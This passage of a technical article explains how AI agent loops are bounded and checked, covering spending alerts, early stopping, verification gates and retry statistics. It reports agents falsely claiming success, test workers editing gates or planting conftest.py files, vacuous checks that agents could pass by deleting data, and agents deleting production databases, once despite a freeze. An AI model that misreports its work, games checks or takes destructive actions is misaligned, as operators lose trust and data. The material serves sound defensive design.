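The delay *d* can also be long. InfoQ reports that AWS's billing data lags by up to 24 hours. The DN42 agent's bill averaged about $272 an hour, so even an alert set at $10 might have arrived only after most of the $6,531 had been spent. For the accounting agent, the same alert might have arrived 23 hours after the run ended. AWS can also act automatically when spending reaches a budget threshold, for example by withdrawing permissions, without waiting for a person. But this response relies on the same late data, so it can't guarantee a maximum bill either.

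Two cases that didn't involve runaway agents show how far a bill can exceed an alert. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes a consultant in Australia with a A$10 budget on his account. An attacker used an exposed key overnight, and the bill came to A$25,672.86. In *How a 4-Hour Overnight Fine-Tune for My Boyfriend*, a student describes setting a £5 alert before training a model. The training took about four hours and cost £11,550. If the charges built up evenly, the job passed £5 after about six seconds.

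Alerts based on an agent's actions arrive sooner than alerts based on its bill. AWS records a request to start a server within minutes, and InfoQ recommends alerting on those records. A five-minute delay costs about $23 at the DN42 agent's average rate and more than $4,000 at the accounting agent's rate. In both cases, someone still has to respond to the alert.

A monthly invoice works like an alert that can arrive up to a month late, and thirty days at the DN42 agent's rate would cost about $196,000. A company's annual budget may not stop the spending either, because it is often only a plan. Lichtenberg mentions reports that Uber used up its 2026 AI coding budget within four months.

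A scaffold enforces a spending limit if it reserves money before each paid action, as it can for model calls. It doesn't need the cloud provider's billing data, because it can add up the maximum cost of everything it has approved. That total is complete only if every paid request goes through the scaffold. An agent with a cloud key in its own shell can rent servers without going through the scaffold, so only the scaffold should be able to read the key.

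## Stopping early, and stopping with the work done

A step budget gives every task the same maximum number of steps. A loop that always runs to its maximum wastes steps on easy tasks and cuts off hard ones that need more. Many systems in which one model drafts an answer and another criticises it run for a fixed number of rounds and return the last draft.

In *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, Sahil Shrivastava tries to end such a loop as soon as further rounds stop helping.

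### When the drafts stop changing

After each round, an embedding model turns the draft into a list of 384 numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. The scaffold calculates the cosine distance between this list and the previous one, which is 0 if they point in the same direction and at most 2. Another model, the judge, gives the draft a quality score between 0 and 1. The scaffold then ends the loop if any of four conditions holds:

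1. The critic approves the draft.
2. The last two distances are both below 0.06.
3. The quality score has not risen since the previous round (the scaffold skips this test in the earliest rounds).
4. The loop has reached its maximum number of rounds.

Shrivastava describes the rule as waiting until the drafts have stopped changing and also stopped improving, but in the printed code either is enough.

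One question was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera. The distances after rounds 2, 3 and 4 were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the loop ended after round 4 instead of round 6. By then the draft had grown from 16 words to 162.

The first three conditions depend on what the models write, so they can't guarantee a useful maximum number of rounds. If the models may output anything, the writer can alternate between two unrelated drafts while the judge raises the score by a tiny amount each time. The termination proof therefore uses only the fourth condition.

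An earlier version of the project made the stronger claim that the loop was a Banach contraction, a process in which each repetition brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed factor. Such a process always settles on a single result, so the convergence of the drafts would have guaranteed an early stop. Shrivastava dropped the claim because nobody has proved that a language model has such a factor, and because the same input can produce different drafts. In the experiment, the distance fell on average from one round to the next, but it fell in every round in only about 5% of runs.

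### What early stopping saved

Shrivastava tested the rule on 60 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several passages. A small Llama model with 8 billion parameters served as writer, critic and judge. The loop produced six drafts per question, and every stopping rule chose from the same six, so no rule could do better just because it had better drafts to choose from.

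| Rule | Average rounds | Tokens, compared with six rounds | Quality score, compared with six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance condition and maximum only | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| All four conditions | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Always three rounds | 3 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Always the first draft | 1 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Draft with the highest score | 2.73 | +170% | +0.115 |

The full rule stopped early but more than doubled token use because it ran the judge in every round. The distance condition alone saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality, though the scores were too noisy to rule out a drop of 0.02.

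A fixed limit of three rounds saved more than the distance condition and scored about the same. Stopping at the first draft saved the most and scored highest, although its lead could be due to chance. The distance condition can't stop there because it needs two distances, and therefore three drafts. The experiment is good evidence that six rounds were too many for these questions, but it gives no reason to prefer the distance condition to a lower fixed limit. The result might differ for long documents, because HotpotQA's short answers leave little to revise.

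The last row of the table suggests that a much better draft often exists but that no practical rule finds it, and Shrivastava considers finding it the main open problem. Some of that draft's apparent advantage must be noise, however, because the same noisy scores both choose the draft and measure its quality. If all six drafts were equally good and the judge's errors had a standard deviation of 0.09, the highest score would still be about 0.11 above the average.

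### Attempts without progress

Bhardwaj and colleagues' engine uses a test that takes less computation: it stops a node after several attempts in a row change nothing. With a limit of ten attempts, stopping after three without progress would save up to seven attempts, or nearly six minutes at the median turn length.

Neither this test nor the distance condition can make a run longer, because each only adds a way for the loop to end. But they make different mistakes. The file comparison counts any edit as progress, even when an agent keeps adding and deleting the same comment. The distance condition would ignore those edits, but it might also ignore a one-digit correction that makes a wrong answer right.

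They also differ in what the caller gets. The engine records a node as failed when it stops it for lack of progress, while the drafting loop returns its latest draft as the answer. That draft may still contain a mistake, because a writer that repeats the same mistake in every draft can satisfy the distance condition.

### Reaching the goal and reporting it

In the basic agent loop, the model decides when the task is done. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, measured how well models make this decision. Each of 20 models controlled an agent in simulated houses through 1,000 short tasks, such as turning on a lamp. The models saw only camera images and had to end each task with a report. The researchers separately scored whether the agent had reached the goal and whether it had also reported this correctly.

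Two of the models reached the goal almost equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of tasks. But one reached it and reported it correctly in 37.1% of tasks, and the other, InternVL3.5-38B, in only 17.4%. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 tasks. In 201 of these it never sent a report and carried on, mostly by moving around the house, until it ran out of steps.

Other models stopped too soon. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, ended 69.9% of its tasks with a false report. Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed most closely, the agent had made no progress towards the goal in between 65% and 88% of false claims of success.

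Newer models do better, though they still make both mistakes. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 25 tasks with a simulated two-armed robot and compared their final claims with the results of a hidden checking program. GPT-6 Astra claimed success in 3 of its 20 failed attempts. Claude Opus 5 did so in 13 of 38 failed attempts with one scaffold and 11 of 41 with another. About 5% of GPT-6 Astra's claims of success were false, compared with about 27% of Claude Opus 5's. Four Claude Opus 5 runs had also already succeeded when limits on tool calls or time cut them off.

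Ignoring the model's claim that it has finished doesn't get the task done either. In a case from *RobotWorld* (2026), an agent running on Kimi K3 declared at step 861 that it had finished sweeping some blocks. The simulation continued to its limit of 1,000 steps, but the agent was never told that its claim was wrong, and it did not complete the task in the remaining 139.

### A gate that ignores the worker's claim

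A gate can give the agent that information by rejecting its work. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that in their engine no result counts as done just because the worker claims it is. Only one line of the loop procedure returns "done", and its condition depends only on the gate's verdict. The gate receives the files but not the worker's account of what it did. A graph is done only when every node is, so the log of a finished graph must contain an accepting verdict for each node. The proof holds under the arbitrary-output assumption because the decision does not use anything the model writes about its own success.

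The worker must also be unable to change the gate. After every turn, the engine checks the gate's code and reference data, and it ends the run if either has changed. It also ends the run if the worker adds a file such as `conftest.py`, which can change which tests the Python tool pytest runs. Bhardwaj and colleagues tried workers that claimed success without doing anything, edited the gate or planted such a file, and the engine accepted none of the workers' results.

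For contrast, the paper describes an agent scaffold that DeepSeek released in August 2026. It caps the number of rounds, so it terminates if every round does. But its documentation describes completion as "worker self-declaration" and leaves an independent evaluator for later.

### Gates that accept an empty file

The theorem guarantees that a gate accepted the work, but the gate may have been wrong. One gate in the engine's catalogue checked that a ledger's debits equaled its credits and that every transaction had a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so an agent could pass by deleting every transaction. The prompt forbade this, but the gate didn't check for it.

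Another gate was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It built its search pattern from a list of known law reports, so it did not detect citations to any series missing from the list, and it passed a document that cited an invented case.

Bhardwaj and colleagues call a check *vacuous* if it passes when the thing it checks is absent. They found 47 defects in gates that had already passed review and shipped. In 34 cases a gate accepted defective work, including 14 where it still did so after a partial fix. In two cases a gate rejected correct work, and in 11 it reported that it couldn't judge work it should have rejected. They describe all 47 as vacuous checks, but those last 13 don't fit their definition because the gate didn't pass the work.

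They found most of these defects by deliberately damaging finished work. For 171 samples, a program emptied a file or replaced its contents with blanks or filler. For another 38, AI agents that had seen the task but not the gate wrote changes that satisfied the task's wording but defeated its purpose. After the repairs, the gates accepted none of the 209 samples, which puts the error rate for such defects below about 1.8% with 95% confidence. The gates also accepted all 62 samples with harmless changes, which shows that they don't simply reject everything.

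But the authors had repaired the gates using these same kinds of damage, so they left the gates unchanged and tried a new kind. It kept a file's structure but removed its content, leaving, for example, headings with no text beneath them and functions that did nothing. The gates accepted 14 of these 60 samples, or 23.3%. Three of the 14 were documents with all the required headings and nothing under them. The authors had already fixed that fault in the gate for one type of document but not in the gates for the other three.

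The first count was 21 of 67. The authors then removed seven samples because they judged that the damage hadn't broken the requirement. For instance, one gate required tests to contain no fixed delays, and emptied tests still meet that requirement. The resulting 23.3% (14 of 60) therefore depends partly on their judgement. It also doesn't predict how often a gate will accept a real agent's mistakes, because the authors chose the defects.

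Rykhtik (2026), in *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models*, measured gate errors on mistakes that models actually made. Two small models wrote programs for 72 tasks. The gate ran only the public examples for each task, and a fuller set of hidden tests later showed which programs were correct. The gate accepted 69 programs from the first model, of which 25 failed the hidden tests, and 62 from the second, of which 11 failed. The gate was weak by design, and 16 of the 40 Python tasks had no examples to run, so for those it checked little more than whether the program loaded.

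Accepting a wrong answer also prevents a retry. The first model got 35 of the 72 tasks wrong on its first answer, and the gate rejected only 18 of those answers. Even if every retry had succeeded, the success rate would have risen from 51.4% to only 76.4%. In the experiment, retrying by asking the model for a fresh answer raised it to 59.7%.

### Retrying until the gate accepts

More attempts give an agent more chances to succeed, but they also give the gate more chances to make a mistake. Suppose every attempt is defective and the gate wrongly accepts each one with an independent probability of 5%. The probability that it accepts at least one of ten attempts is

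1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

Repairs have the same effect. In the invoice graph, Balance has four attempts per pass, which gives a 19% chance of a wrong acceptance. With two repairs it can make 12 attempts, and the chance rises to 46%.

Usually some attempts are correct. If an attempt is correct and accepted with probability *a*, and wrong and accepted with probability *b*, then an accepted result is wrong with probability *b*/(*a* + *b*), according to *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026). This assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. If the agent is right 60% of the time and the gate accepts all correct work and 5% of wrong work, about 3% of accepted results are wrong. On a task so hard that the agent is right only 5% of the time, the same gate produces the following outcomes:

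| Attempts allowed | Correct result accepted | Wrong result accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 10 | 33% | 31% | 36% |
| No limit | 51% | 49% | 0% |

An acceptance therefore means much less on a hard task than on an easy one. The number of attempts also matters, so an operator who sees only that the gate accepted a result can't tell how much to trust it.

The independence assumption is often false. A gate that misses an error once will probably miss it again, so *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) lets the rate of wrong acceptances vary from task to task. In an extreme case, a gate accepts every defective attempt on 5% of tasks and none on the rest. Its average rate is still 5%, but ten defective attempts at one task have a 5% chance of a wrong acceptance, compared with 40% under independence. Running this gate twice on the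 same work wouldn't help, because it would repeat any mistake.

Variation between tasks can only lower the 40%, but a rate that rises during a run can raise it. An agent that reads the gate's objections after each attempt may learn to satisfy the gate without doing the task. Bhardwaj and colleagues propose measuring whether this happens but don't yet have enough data.

Adding a second check can make a loop with retries more likely to end with a wrong result. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if a result must pass both an ordinary gate and a model acting as judge, the judge can't increase the rate of wrong acceptances, however bad it is, but this holds only for a single attempt. If the agent that is right 60% of the time is given a judge that rejects 95% of correct work and accepts everything else that passes the gate, each attempt has a 3% chance of a correct acceptance and a 2% chance of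 a wrong one. Over ten attempts, the chance of ending with a wrong result rises from about 3% to 16%, because each time the judge rejects correct work, the agent tries again and a wrong result has another chance to pass. An attacker who can persuade the judge to reject correct work could exploit this.

### Harm within the limit

In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to PC Gamer, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a credential. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports the founder's account that a single request to the cloud provider, Railway, deleted both the database and its backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*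 (2026) lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, though PC Gamer says the incident ended well thanks to Railway.

A one-step budget, a ten-second timeout or a spending limit of a few dollars would all have allowed this request. A gate wouldn't have prevented it either, because it checks the result after the worker has acted. The gate could have rejected the attempt, but the database would still have been missing when the next attempt started.

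A limit on the number of actions limits the total harm only if the harm from each action is also limited. Suppose a customer-service agent can issue refunds of up to $50 and is limited to 20 steps. If it can make one refund per step, it can give away at most $1,000. If each reply can request 100 refunds, the maximum is $100,000, so the scaffold should count refunds as well as steps. This calculation isn't possible for some actions, such as the DN42 agent renting servers without an end date.

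Telling an agent to stay within a limit doesn't enforce the limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a case from July 2025 in which an agent deleted a production database during a change freeze. The agent had acknowledged the instruction to leave the database alone, but nothing in the software enforced the freeze.

The scaffold can refuse a dangerous tool call before running it, but this is difficult if the agent has a general shell, because a harmless-looking command can run a script that deletes a database. Restricting the credentials the agent can reach is more reliable. If those credentials work only in the test environment, a request to delete the live database fails however the agent sends it. Backups need separate protection, such as an account that the agent's credentials can't open, or a provider that waits several days before carrying out a deletion.
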